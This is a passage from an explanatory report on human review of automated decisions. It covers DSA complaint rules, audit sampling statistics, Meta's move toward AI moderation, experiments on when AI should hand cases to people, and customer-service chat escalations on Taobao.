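Appeals are much worse at finding harmful posts that stay up. The person who posted the material has no complaint, the people who enjoy it won't report it, and the person it harms may never see it. Users can therefore miss a fault in the software. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) disclosed a bug that had reduced the amount of content Facebook acted on under its rules against organized hate, and people whose posts stayed up because of it had no reason to appeal.

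Users who report a post can usually contest a refusal to remove it, but on some platforms hardly anyone does. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, received 153 reporter appeals in the period covered by its *Appeals by Reporters* and 161 in the period covered by its *Report Appeals*. Of these 314 appeals, one succeeded and 303 were invalid, generally because they did not contest a decision on an earlier report.

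An outside body, Appeals Centre Europe, has had more success. It settles disputes between users and six social media platforms, although its decisions are not binding. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) says that 39% of the 12,400 eligible disputes it received in the year to March 2026 came from people or organizations that wanted a platform to remove something. The Centre examined more than 2,100 posts that platforms had left up and disagreed with the platform on 63% of them. It also examined nearly 600 removed posts and disagreed on 52%. It examined fewer removed posts partly because only the platform can supply a post it has deleted, whereas the Centre can often follow a link to one that is still online.

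So appeals can expose missed violations when people have a free and independent place to take them. But each of these cases began with a person who saw the post, recognized a violation, reported it and persisted after the platform refused. The 63% rate covers only that unusual group, so it can't be used to estimate how many harmful posts remain among the billions that nobody disputes. The cases are still useful leads for an auditor.

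Reporting illegal content is also hard work, because a notice under EU law needs a reasoned explanation. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help people write one. Their 450 participants looked for two illegal posts in a feed of 12 and chose the German legal provision that each one broke. Some got a single AI suggestion with a rationale, some got AI arguments for and against several provisions, and some got no help. When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose more accurately than those who saw one suggestion. Compared with no help, the single suggestion did not improve participants' explanations and sometimes made them worse.

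### The European rule on complaints

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law behind these appeals, gives a right to complain both to users whose posts a platform restricts and to people whose reports it rejects. Under Article 20(6), the platform must decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. Software may still make the original decision alone. The rule in effect lets a user force a handoff to a person, but it does not apply to errors that nobody contests.

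The rule also leaves open how closely the staff must look. One reviewer could read each complaint from scratch, while another could approve an answer that software had prepared. Kath and colleagues describe language models that summarize evidence for reviewers and draft explanations of decisions. A reviewer who relies on such a summary may miss whatever the model left out. (What the law counts as meaningful review is a separate question.)

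The number of complaints does not justify skipping human review. At one minute each, reviewing the 45.3 million complaints in Maynard's tally would take 755,000 hours, or about 840 people working full-time for half a year. Google Search alone accounted for 17.8 million of them. Some of the richest companies in the world would share this work and could afford it, although many complaints need more than a minute.

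It is hard to tell how much difference Article 20(6) has made. Platforms reverse millions of decisions, but YouTube was already reversing half of appealed decisions in 2020, before the DSA existed. A fair test would compare complaints decided with and without human supervision, but the published totals don't separate them. A reviewer who receives no explanation from the user has little to work with beyond what the software already had, and in October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026), a law firm's note, interprets the Commission's findings as a signal that robust appeals are a core obligation, with fines of up to 6% of global revenue for failures.

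The DSA also requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict a post, and the European Commission collects these statements in a public database. Each entry records whether the platform used automation to find the post and to make the decision. Researchers can use the database to calculate the automated share of restrictions, but that share is not an error rate, and the database has no entries for posts that platforms left up.

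### Auditing the automated band

A random audit doesn't depend on anyone complaining, and it can cover posts the software left up as well as those it removed. But people need to check a large number of decisions.

If the true error rate is *p*, the probability that a random sample of *n* decisions contains no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when *p* is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. After a clean audit of 600 decisions, the platform can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 0.5%. A million automated decisions could still contain nearly 5,000 errors. The platform would need a clean sample of 6,000 to lower the bound to 0.05%.

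A small audit that finds errors also gives an imprecise estimate of the error rate. Three errors in 600 decisions give an estimate of 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 1.5%, or 1,000 to 15,000 errors per million decisions. Estimating a rate of 0.5% to within a tenth of a percentage point takes a sample of about 19,000 decisions. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them takes about 160 hours, which a large platform can easily staff but a small one may not be able to.

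Auditors also make mistakes, which can greatly inflate the measured error rate when real errors are rare. If auditors misjudge 1% of decisions, a true error rate of 0.5% will appear as about 1.5%, because most of the apparent errors will be correct decisions that an auditor misjudged. Having two people judge each decision and a third settle disagreements would bring the measured rate down to about 0.53%, provided their mistakes are independent. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes this kind of check for the samples the company uses to measure wrongful removals. However, the auditors may all make the same mistake on a post that is difficult for everyone.

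Rare, severe harms require a different sample. Suppose that 50 of the million automated decisions left up a credible threat to a child. A random audit of 600 decisions has about a 3% chance of including any of them. Now suppose that 10,000 of the decisions share a warning sign, such as a cluster of new accounts contacting minors, and that 40 of the 50 threats are among them. A random audit of 600 from that group has about a 92% chance of finding at least one.

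This is a stratified sample, in which the auditors divide the decisions into groups and check a larger share of the risky ones. To estimate the total number of errors, they have to weight each group's error rate by the group's size. Two errors among the 600 decisions checked in the risky group represent about 33 in the whole group, but the auditors shouldn't apply that rate to the other 990,000 decisions. They should keep sampling those at random as well, because the warning signs are based on harms that somebody already suspects.

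A good average can also hide a serious weakness in one group of cases. *No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on comments about user-written fact-checks on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Because most comments were harmless, an older type of classifier judged 79% of them correctly while finding almost none of the toxic ones. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate model, judged 92% correctly. Yet on average the ten models caught only 36.4% of toxic comments that supported a fact-check. An auditor who looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss this weakness, but would find it by sampling supportive comments separately.

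### Meta's higher bar for removal

Meta already samples some of what its reviewers would not otherwise see. It publishes precision (the share of removals that were correct) and prevalence (the estimated share of views that go to posts that break the rules). Prevalence includes violations that stayed up, so Meta can learn about missed violations from more than appeals. Both measures became important after January 2025, when Meta said it would require much higher confidence before its systems removed a post and would focus its automated searches on the most serious violations.

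Removing fewer posts will usually reduce the number of wrongful removals even if the software gets no better. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025), Meta's mistaken removals fell by half, while total removals, including those for hateful content and bullying, fell by as much as 50%. If both fell by half, the same share of removals would still be wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) later reported that mistakes had fallen by more than 75%, which suggests that the remaining removals became more accurate, but that figure covers only the United States. Appeals also fell, but they would have fallen whether or not Meta was missing more violations.

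Critics expected a steep rise in harmful content. In *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and bullying. Removals did not fall that far, and Meta reported that the prevalence of harmful content was largely unchanged at first. In the third quarter of 2025, it reported more nudity and violent content on both platforms and more bullying on Facebook. Meta attributed the increases largely to better training for the reviewers who label its samples. That may be right, but the effect of the January change remains uncertain because Meta changed its measuring method in the same year as its removal policy.

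Meta's first precision figures, for the third quarter of 2025, were more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. The company also said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Both can be true because Meta removes so little of what people post, but the second figure makes the system sound far more accurate. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages of about 91% and 92% at the end of June 2026, so roughly one removal in 12 was still wrong. These figures combine decisions by people and by software, so they don't measure the accuracy of the automated band alone.

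Quarterly averages can also hide short failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug more than doubled wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025. A small daily audit might include too few cases to reveal such a jump, so a platform also needs to watch for sudden changes in the number of removals.

### Fewer moderators

Meta and TikTok have since moved to reduce the role of human moderators. TikTok announced in August 2025 that a reorganization had put several hundred moderation jobs in Britain at risk, as it shifted work to automated systems and other locations. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture among the companies that have supplied these contractors. Under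 Meta's plan, people would still play a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

By June 2026, language models had taken over about half of Meta's requests for human review, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Meta might cut human review by more than 90% for some types of content, though people still usually handled appeals.

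Meta says that in early tests its new systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They also stopped an account takeover by connecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which would have looked harmless to a reviewer. Reviewers might therefore have missed some of the violations that stayed in the automated band for years, even if they had been shown them.

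Meta employees gave the Guardian a less favorable account in November 2026. One described "skeleton teams", some cut by half or two-thirds, according to the Guardian report quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026). *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that staff said the AI struggles with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users now find it harder to get a wrong decision fixed. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations.

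Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose human moderators make 100 mistakes, 95 of them in widely used languages and 5 in a less common one. If the AI makes 77 mistakes in the widely used languages and 10 in the less common one, it has made 13% fewer mistakes overall but twice as many in the less common language. Separate audits for each language would reveal the increase. Meta samples several languages for its precision figure, but the headline result is a single number for each platform.

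Meta is also changing how it measures missed violations: in March 2026 it said AI tools would help estimate prevalence, starting with its next reports. The next report showed nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credited to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. The improvement may be real, but if similar models decide which posts stay up and then label the samples, they may miss the same violations twice, making prevalence appear to fall. To rule that out, people would have to label part of the sample without seeing the models' labels.

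## How the choice of cases changes reviewers' accuracy

At the fraud desk described earlier, analysts erred more often on the doubtful payments that the AI handed over than on ordinary ones. A handoff boundary can also affect reviewers' accuracy by making fraud or abuse much rarer or much more common in their queue than in the service as a whole. What the AI tells reviewers about a case can also affect how hard they look at it.

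Reviewers can be noticeably less accurate on the cases handed to them simply because those cases are harder. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people without AI help correctly judged 69% of all statements but only 64% of those on which the AI was unsure. A company that handed over the unsure statements and relied on the overall figure would expect 31 errors in every 100 and get 36.

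### An accuracy curve instead of an error rate

Agarwal and colleagues replace the single error rate with a curve, *V*(*x*). Their AI gives each statement a calibrated probability *x* of being true, and *V*(*x*) is the probability that a person who sees *x* classifies the statement correctly.

When the AI decides alone, it answers "true" if *x* is above 0.5 and "false" if it is below. A "true" answer is right with probability *x* and a "false" answer with probability 1 − *x*, so the AI's accuracy is max(*x*, 1 − *x*). To get the most cases right, the operator should automate wherever the reviewer's accuracy, *V*(*x*), is below max(*x*, 1 − *x*) and hand over the rest. At a rating of 0.9, handing over a case helps only if the reviewer is right more than 90% of the time. At 0.5 the AI is right half the time, so any reviewer who does better than chance will help.

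This is Chow's rule with free reviews and a reviewer error rate, 1 − *V*(*x*), that varies with the rating. At the fraud desk, a review cost $0.50 and an error cost $10, so the reviewer would have to be more than five percentage points more accurate than the automated system to justify a review.

A perfectly rational reviewer who can see the AI's rating would never do worse than the AI, because they could copy its answer whenever they had no better information. *V*(*x*) drops below max(*x*, 1 − *x*) only if people override the AI and are wrong more often than right when they do. The argument for automating confident cases therefore depends partly on how badly people use the AI's advice.

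The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on *x*, not on the rule that produced it. Someone who sees "57%" should do equally well whether that is the rating of one statement or the average for a whole batch. If so, an operator can show reviewers every rating for a while, measure the curve once, and predict how any boundary would perform without trying it. The assumption can fail because a batch of obviously true and obviously false statements might average 50% and people would still get nearly all of them right, whereas a single statement rated 50% may be hard for everybody.

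### The fact-checking experiment

The participants were American adults from an online panel, with no training in fact-checking. They judged statements that annotators had written from Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance to win $20, which was higher if they were more accurate. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers told participants that the AI's ratings were calibrated, and showed them the right answer after each statement.

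In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements, always with the AI's rating in view. They were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. But the gap between people's accuracy and the AI's varied widely with the AI's rating. At a rating of 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. At ratings below 0.33 or above 0.69, they did worse than the AI.

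The researchers used this curve to design several policies and predict how each would perform. In September they tested five policies on 2,000 new people, who each judged eight statements under every policy.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI if confident, otherwise people | The AI's rating | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | Only the share of handed-over statements that are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
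| People, every time | The AI's rating | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People, every time | One of three coarse ratings | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People, every time | Only the overall share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |

For the two policies with automation, measured accuracy combines people's answers on the statements handed to them with the AI's expected accuracy on the rest. The best policy beat the AI working alone by 1.6 points and people who saw every rating by 2.6 points. Both differences are statistically significant but small, considering that people still had to judge nearly half of the statements.

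When the AI was confident, people were less accurate than it was, mainly because they trusted their own judgment too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's underuse of the AI's rating would have added only 0.1. In an earlier study that Agarwal and Moehring wrote with other coauthors, radiologists instead had about the right confidence in their own readings but gave the AI too little weight. A curve measured on amateurs may therefore not predict professionals' accuracy well.

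The general result is not unusual, though. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), another fact-checking experiment, 233 participants averaged 66% accuracy with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

### Whether to show reviewers the AI's rating

Showing people the AI's rating improved their accuracy by 3.5 points when they decided every case. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, showing them the rating added 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

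The AI's ratings are most informative near 0 or 1, but under selective automation, statements with those ratings never reach a person. Reviewers learn very little from a rating of 0.45 or 0.60. The *V*(*x*) curve is nearly flat over that range, so they do about as well with the batch average as with the individual rating.

An operator with a confidence boundary can therefore hide the rating with almost no loss of accuracy. Reviewers who haven't seen the AI's answer can't anchor on it, so their decisions are also better evidence of whether the AI was right, although the experiment didn't measure this benefit. The operator would need to move the boundary slightly, because the best policy without ratings automated everything outside 0.40–0.67 instead of 0.33–0.69. The result applies only to showing reviewers a probability. A summary of the evidence, or a highlighted passage in a long document,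 could help or mislead them much more.

When people must make every decision, the experiment's results support showing them the rating, and a three-level version worked as well as the exact number. This may not hold everywhere, since Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Dreyfuss and Hoong in which a plain recommendation worked better than a full probability. Reviewers in that experiment had no information beyond what the AI had.

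The researchers calculated the effect of exaggerating the rating to make people follow it. Reporting 1 for everything above about 0.75 and 0 for everything below about 0.32 would produce 74.7% accuracy if people took the numbers at face value. Once people learned what the numbers meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly lower than with unexaggerated ratings.

### Effort when the AI is good

If an AI is usually right, people have less reason to check it. In a simple model in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, this means that improving the AI can make the combined result of AI and reviewer worse. Suppose a close look at a case always reveals the right answer, but takes enough effort that reviewers do it only when the AI's answer is more than 20% likely to be wrong. They check everything a useless AI produces and make no mistakes. As the AI improves, they start accepting answers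 that have a 10% or 15% chance of error, so the combined result gets worse before it improves again as the AI nears perfection.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who decided which of 44 job applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applicants came from an international survey of adult skills, so their real test results were known. Recruiters worked either without AI or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always, and they knew which condition they were in. The first 12 applications were practice.

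| AI support | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 seconds | 72.3% |
| About 75% accurate | 30.2 seconds | 75.4% |
| About 85% accurate | 18.8 seconds | 74.4% |
| Over 99% accurate | 18.8 seconds | 84.8% |

The figure for each of the three AIs is the average for recruiters without AI plus that AI's estimated effect. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent much longer on each application than those with the better one, but the one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance. Recruiters with the weaker AI also did better on a finer score that took account of their confidence, though that difference was borderline significant.

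Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, interprets the same numbers differently. The better AI would have been right 85% of the time if the recruiters had always followed it, so their interventions lowered accuracy by about 11 points. Even recruiters with a nearly perfect AI rejected its advice often enough to get 15% of decisions wrong. Collins also notes that the instructions described the two imperfect AIs in different words as well as with different percentages, which makes it hard to tell what the recruiters were reacting to, and doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The model's assumption that careful reading guarantees the right answer also looks weak here, because recruiters without AI were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

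Effort fell less in the fact-checking study. Participants who saw the AI's ratings spent 44.6 seconds on each statement and consulted outside sources for 63% of statements, compared with 48.3 seconds and 69% for those who didn't see the ratings. The quality of their own information hardly changed, except on statements the AI rated below 0.25, where that information would have led them to the right answer 2.7 points less often.

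Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with a drop in effort of nearly 40% among the recruiters, but that figure compares recruiters who had the better AI with those who had the weaker one. Compared with no AI, the better AI reduced recruiters' time by about 7%, which is close to the 8% in the fact-checking study and too small to distinguish from zero. The gap between the two AIs is large because the weaker one made recruiters slow down. Fact-checkers showed a similar pattern, spending about 40% less time on statements with a rating of 1 than on those with a rating of 0.5, though some of the confidently rated statements were probably easier.

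Both results suggest that people work harder when they know the AI is unreliable. That counts in favor of a confidence boundary, which hands over only cases the AI is unsure about. Reviewers who must approve everything, by contrast, mostly see cases where the AI is confident and correct.

### When violations become rare

Reviewers also change what they are willing to flag when there is little to find. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a visual search experiment, published in 2005 by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues, in which people looked for a target among other objects. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the displays did.

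Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Researchers have since found it in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as stubborn. The effect is worse when targets are extremely rare. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, people watching road videos were less likely to report a hazard when hazards were rare, however serious the hazard was.

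The rarity of targets mostly changes how much evidence people want before they say yes. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift toward answering "no" when targets were rare, but no reliable change in people's ability to tell a target from a non-target. Professionals shifted about as much as novices.

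In a standard model of such a shift, the evidence a searcher gets from a display varies normally, with a standard deviation of 1, around 0 if there is no target and around 3 if there is one. A searcher who says yes whenever the evidence exceeds 1.5 will miss 6.7% of targets and raise a false alarm on 6.7% of the other displays. If the searcher raises the threshold to about 2.5, misses rise to 30% and false alarms fall to 0.7%. When only 1% of displays contain a target, this change raises overall accuracy from 93% to 99%. A manager who scored reviewers by the share of decisions they got right would therefore give higher scores to those who used the higher threshold, even though they would miss more than four times as many violations.

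In a review queue, the effect depends on which cases the AI removes. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 posts break the rules, and the AI removes the 900 obvious violations. If moderators check all 9,100 remaining posts, the share that break the rules falls from one in 10 to one in 91. Based on Wolfe's figures, moderators would miss about 30 of the remaining 100 violations, and perhaps more because these are less obvious.

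Now suppose the AI also clears the 8,700 posts with the lowest scores, 20 of which break the rules. The moderators are left with 400 posts, and one in five is a violation. If they miss 15% of those 80, or 12, then 32 violations stay up, including the 20 the AI cleared. The moderators get about the same result with less than a twentieth of the work. A platform with two cutoffs therefore gets some protection from the low-prevalence effect, because violations remain common in the queue. However, no moderator ever sees the 20 violations among the cleared posts.

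Random audits of the automated band are much more exposed to the risk that reviewers miss violations because they are rare. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, a study from Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) note that violations are often rare in what users see. They are then just as rare in a representative sample. If auditors miss 30% of the violations in such a sample, a true rate of 0.5% will look like 0.35%, unless false alarms make up the difference. Sampling risky posts more heavily, as in a stratified audit, makes violations less rare among the posts auditors review.

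Moderators may miss fewer rare cases than people in laboratories do. In much of the research, participants learn after every answer whether they were right, and Caruso and colleagues found that this makes the shift considerably larger. Moderators seldom get such immediate feedback. When people sort items into categories without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect and lead them to widen the rare category. A moderator whose queue no longer contains blatant hate speech might start flagging posts that are merely rude. The published effects may also be inflated, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

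The right remedy depends on why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute misses to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. If they are right, breaks might help more than new instructions would. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven changes, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down, and only one increased detection. That change inserted short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into long stretches without feedback, and it also produced more false alarms.

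A moderation team could copy the method by starting each shift with a short set of known violations. Spreading known violations through the whole queue would take more work, because in the example above the team would have to add 900 of them to the 9,100 posts to bring the share of violations back to one in 10.

Telling reviewers how common violations are in their queue may also help. Agarwal and colleagues considered a policy in which the AI automatically accepts statements it rates above 0.58 and hands the rest to people. People who judged the full mix without AI help were right about 61% of the statements that this policy would hand over. The researchers predict, but did not directly test, that accuracy would rise to 65% if people knew how few of those statements were true, because they would stop expecting most of them to be true.

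### What better AI leaves for people to do

In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. They ran the new model on 5,000 of the statements and combined its ratings with the human accuracy curve from 2024. With web access, Sol was right 86.4% of the time. Under the best boundary, people would judge 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and the gain over full automation would shrink from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. If people made every decision with Sol's ratings in view, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

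Most of the statements that Sol would hand over have ratings near the edge of the range where people do better, so a person adds little to each one. Reviewing 13.9% of cases gains 0.4 points, or about three errors avoided per 100 reviews. Participants took about 45 seconds per handed-over statement, so avoiding one error takes about 25 minutes of work. At the fraud desk's prices, 100 such reviews would cost $50 and save about $29.

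The human contribution may be even smaller, because some of the answers counted as Sol's errors weren't wrong. The researchers checked 20 cases where Sol disagreed with the official answer and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that ratio held generally, Sol's real error rate would be closer to 5% than 14%, though faulty official answers will also have lowered the human participants' scores somewhat.

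These estimates are strong evidence against paying untrained people to check a good model's answers on settled facts, but weaker evidence about a fraud desk or a call center. The participants had a search engine and less than a minute, and Sol could also search the web, so people had little information that the AI lacked. A fraud analyst who can phone the customer has such information, and a moderator who knows a local dialect might too. Their accuracy on doubtful cases could be far above the 62% that the amateurs reached.

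The task was also unusually stable, because the researchers removed statements whose truth changes over time and nobody was inventing new falsehoods to get past the AI, as fraudsters do. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that any fixed rule for combining the AI's and the person's probabilities will sometimes do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless it in effect always follows the same one. This is true even when both give calibrated probabilities. A boundary that improves accuracy on today's cases therefore needs retesting when the cases change.

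The assumption that *V*(*x*) stays the same under every policy held up fairly well. Predictions from the July curve were off by at most 1.6 points. The largest error was for people who saw no ratings, probably because the statements on which the AI was confident were also a little easier for people. But each participant reviewed only eight statements under each policy, with feedback after every one, so the test could not detect changes that develop over months of reviewing, such as boredom or gradual loss of ability. It also kept the human curve fixed while changing the AI, although the recruiters' behavior suggests that people treat a model differently when they know how good it is.

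The *V*(*x*) rule also does not account for random audits, which send people cases that the AI is expected to judge better than they would. An operator has to budget for these audits separately.

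## Handing a customer to a person in mid-conversation

Unlike an analyst reviewing a suspicious payment, a worker who takes over a customer chat deals with someone who has already spent several minutes with the AI, may have received a wrong answer from it, and expects a reply within seconds. The timing of the handoff therefore affects how hard the case is, as well as who handles it.

### What triggers an escalation

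Sorting customers by query type happens before the AI has answered anything, so it stops working when a customer opens with a simple question and moves on to a harder one. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace in China, dealt with this problem by using an algorithm that followed each chat and passed it to a worker if the customer's request moved outside the categories the AI could handle.

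A customer can also ask for a person. This is the easiest signal to interpret, but some customers don't know they can ask, and a company can hide the option. Another trigger is a set number of failed attempts. The software has to recognize each failure, which is easy if the customer replies "no, that's wrong" and hard if the customer goes quiet.

Some statements from a customer justify a handoff no matter how confident the AI is, because an error would do so much harm. Examples include mentioning suicide, a stolen card, or an emergency on Salt Lake County's non-emergency line.

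Finally, software can look for frustration. Taobao's second algorithm searched customers' messages for signs of it, including doubts about the identity or competence of whoever was answering. Mild annoyance is hard to detect in text. Wang and colleagues used a language model to label chats for their analysis, and its labels for customers' mood during the chat matched human annotators' 87% of the time, the lowest agreement of their seven measures. One customer wrote, "Hello, why can I not use the red envelopes?" (a kind of promotion). The annotators saw slight frustration, but the model rated the message neutral, apparently because of the polite greeting.

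A frustration trigger also works only once the customer is unhappy. Counting failed attempts can trigger the handoff sooner, and sorting queries well by type can avoid the failure altogether.

### What the worker needs to know

One of the Taobao chats shows how information can get lost in a handoff. A customer told the AI that they had paid 653 yuan for a product but received a refund of only 598, and sent a screenshot of the refund. The AI replied that the refund had gone through and that nothing was wrong with it. A worker then took over, asked the customer to wait, and asked them to confirm an order number. The customer confirmed it and repeated the price. The worker found that the refund had left out a service fee and returned the rest of the money.

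To avoid the repetition, the worker would have needed the order number, the two amounts and the screenshot. The worker also needed to know that the AI had wrongly told the customer there was no problem, because a person who repeats a wrong answer will annoy the customer more than the AI did. In other chats, a worker might need to know what the AI has promised or already done, such as canceling an order. Knowing what triggered the handoff also helps, because a customer with an unusual question needs a different opening from one who is angry.

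An AI-written summary saves reading time, but here it might have read "customer asked about refund; refund processed correctly." A worker who relied on that could have closed the chat while the money was still missing. The worker should therefore be able to see the customer's own messages next to the summary.

### How containment targets delay the handoff

Many companies track containment, the share of chats that end without a transfer to a person. A manager can raise it by improving the AI, but also by letting the AI try more times before it transfers the customer.

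Suppose 1,000 customers start a chat and the AI's first answer helps 600 of them. If the other 400 go to a worker at once, containment (the share of chats that end without a worker) is 60%. If the AI makes a second attempt instead, it helps 60 more and 40 customers give up, which raises containment to 70%. A third attempt helps 15 and another 45 give up, which raises containment to 76%. Of the 160 customers added to containment by the extra attempts, 75 got help and 85 gave up. The remaining 240 reach a worker after three failed attempts instead of one.

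Whether another attempt is worthwhile depends on the probability *q* that it will succeed. If a worker's time on a chat costs *h* and a failed attempt does harm worth *d*, the AI should try again only when

*qh* > (1 − *q*)*d*, which is the same as *q* > *d*/(*h* + *d*).

With $4 for the worker's time and $1 for the harm, the AI needs at least a 20% chance of success to justify another try. The second attempt in the example succeeds for 60 of 400 customers, or 15%, so the company should hand over after the first failure. A containment target in effect sets *d* to zero, so any chance of success justifies another try. It also rewards the company for customers who give up, because they use no more of a worker's time than customers whose problems the AI has solved.

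A company can correct part of this by counting a chat as contained only if the customer doesn't come back about the same issue. Alibaba tracks repeat contacts over seven days. The correction can be large, since 43% of customers came back in the chats Wang and colleagues studied, but the chats of customers who leave for good still count as contained.

### The Taobao experiment

The best evidence on mid-conversation handoffs comes from the experiment on Taobao in August 2024, which involved 647 remote gig workers in customer service. They had about a year's experience on average, usually had three chats open at once, and followed set procedures for common problems.

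Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of them to work with an AI agent built on a large language model, while the other 345 kept handling every chat themselves. The AI took only chats about standardized issues, which Alibaba labeled AI-eligible. Each of these chats had a designated worker, who could watch it on a separate screen and take over at any time. The two algorithms also monitored the chat and could force a handoff. A worker who took over a chat finished it. Workers with the AI agent still handled all their ineligible chats from start to finish.

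The data cover 680,676 chats, from two weeks before the AI's introduction on August 15 until the end of the month. Only 39,432 (5.8%) were AI-eligible. Alibaba labeled the control group's chats in the same way, so Wang and colleagues could compare the same kinds of chats across the two groups. They estimated how much more each outcome changed for workers with the AI than for workers without it.

| Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts within seven days | Customer rating (1 to 5) |
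|---|---|---|---|
| AI-eligible | 15% shorter | 2.3 points higher, not significant | 0.41 lower |
| AI-ineligible | 1.8% shorter | 0.2 points higher, not significant | 0.09 higher |
| All | 3.1% shorter | 0.3 points higher, not significant | 0.06 higher, not significant |

The average rating was 3.57, so a drop of 0.41 is substantial. It barely shows in the average for all chats because so few were eligible. A manager who looked only at overall averages would have seen faster service and no loss of quality.

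Wang and colleagues conclude that the AI had little effect on whether customers got their problems solved. That conclusion is too strong for eligible chats, because the 95% confidence interval for the change in repeat contacts runs from a slight decrease to an increase of about five per 100 chats. When they repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, they found a statistically significant increase of 2.5 per 100 chats.

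The improvement in ineligible chats is more surprising, because the AI was not involved in them. Workers who had the AI switched away from these chats slightly less often and spent about six seconds less on other things during each one. The researchers attribute this to the AI taking over some of the workers' load and freeing their attention. The reduction in load must have been small, though, because the AI finished only about a third of the eligible chats alone, or roughly 2% of all these workers' chats.

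### Three ways a chat reached a worker

The researchers also compared what happened after different kinds of escalation. They paired 11,069 AI-started chats with similar chats that control workers had handled from beginning to end. The table shows how the AI-started chats differed from their matches.

| Reason for the handoff | Share of AI-started chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
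| Technical: the algorithm found a request the AI couldn't handle | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional: the algorithm found frustration or doubt | 9% | 50% longer | 6 points higher | 0.93 lower |
| The worker chose to step in | 12% | 10% longer | 3 points lower (borderline) | 0.52 lower |
| No handoff | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

(Wang and colleagues measured duration on a logarithmic scale and read the coefficients as percentages. Their figure for chats with no handoff, a 64.6% drop, is therefore too large, and the table gives the exact conversions.)

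After technical escalations, customers were as satisfied as if a person had served them from the start, although the chat took longer. So customers don't seem to mind the handoff itself. Emotional escalations went badly on all three measures. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, says that bringing in a person "may not be effective at all" when customers have strong negative feelings.

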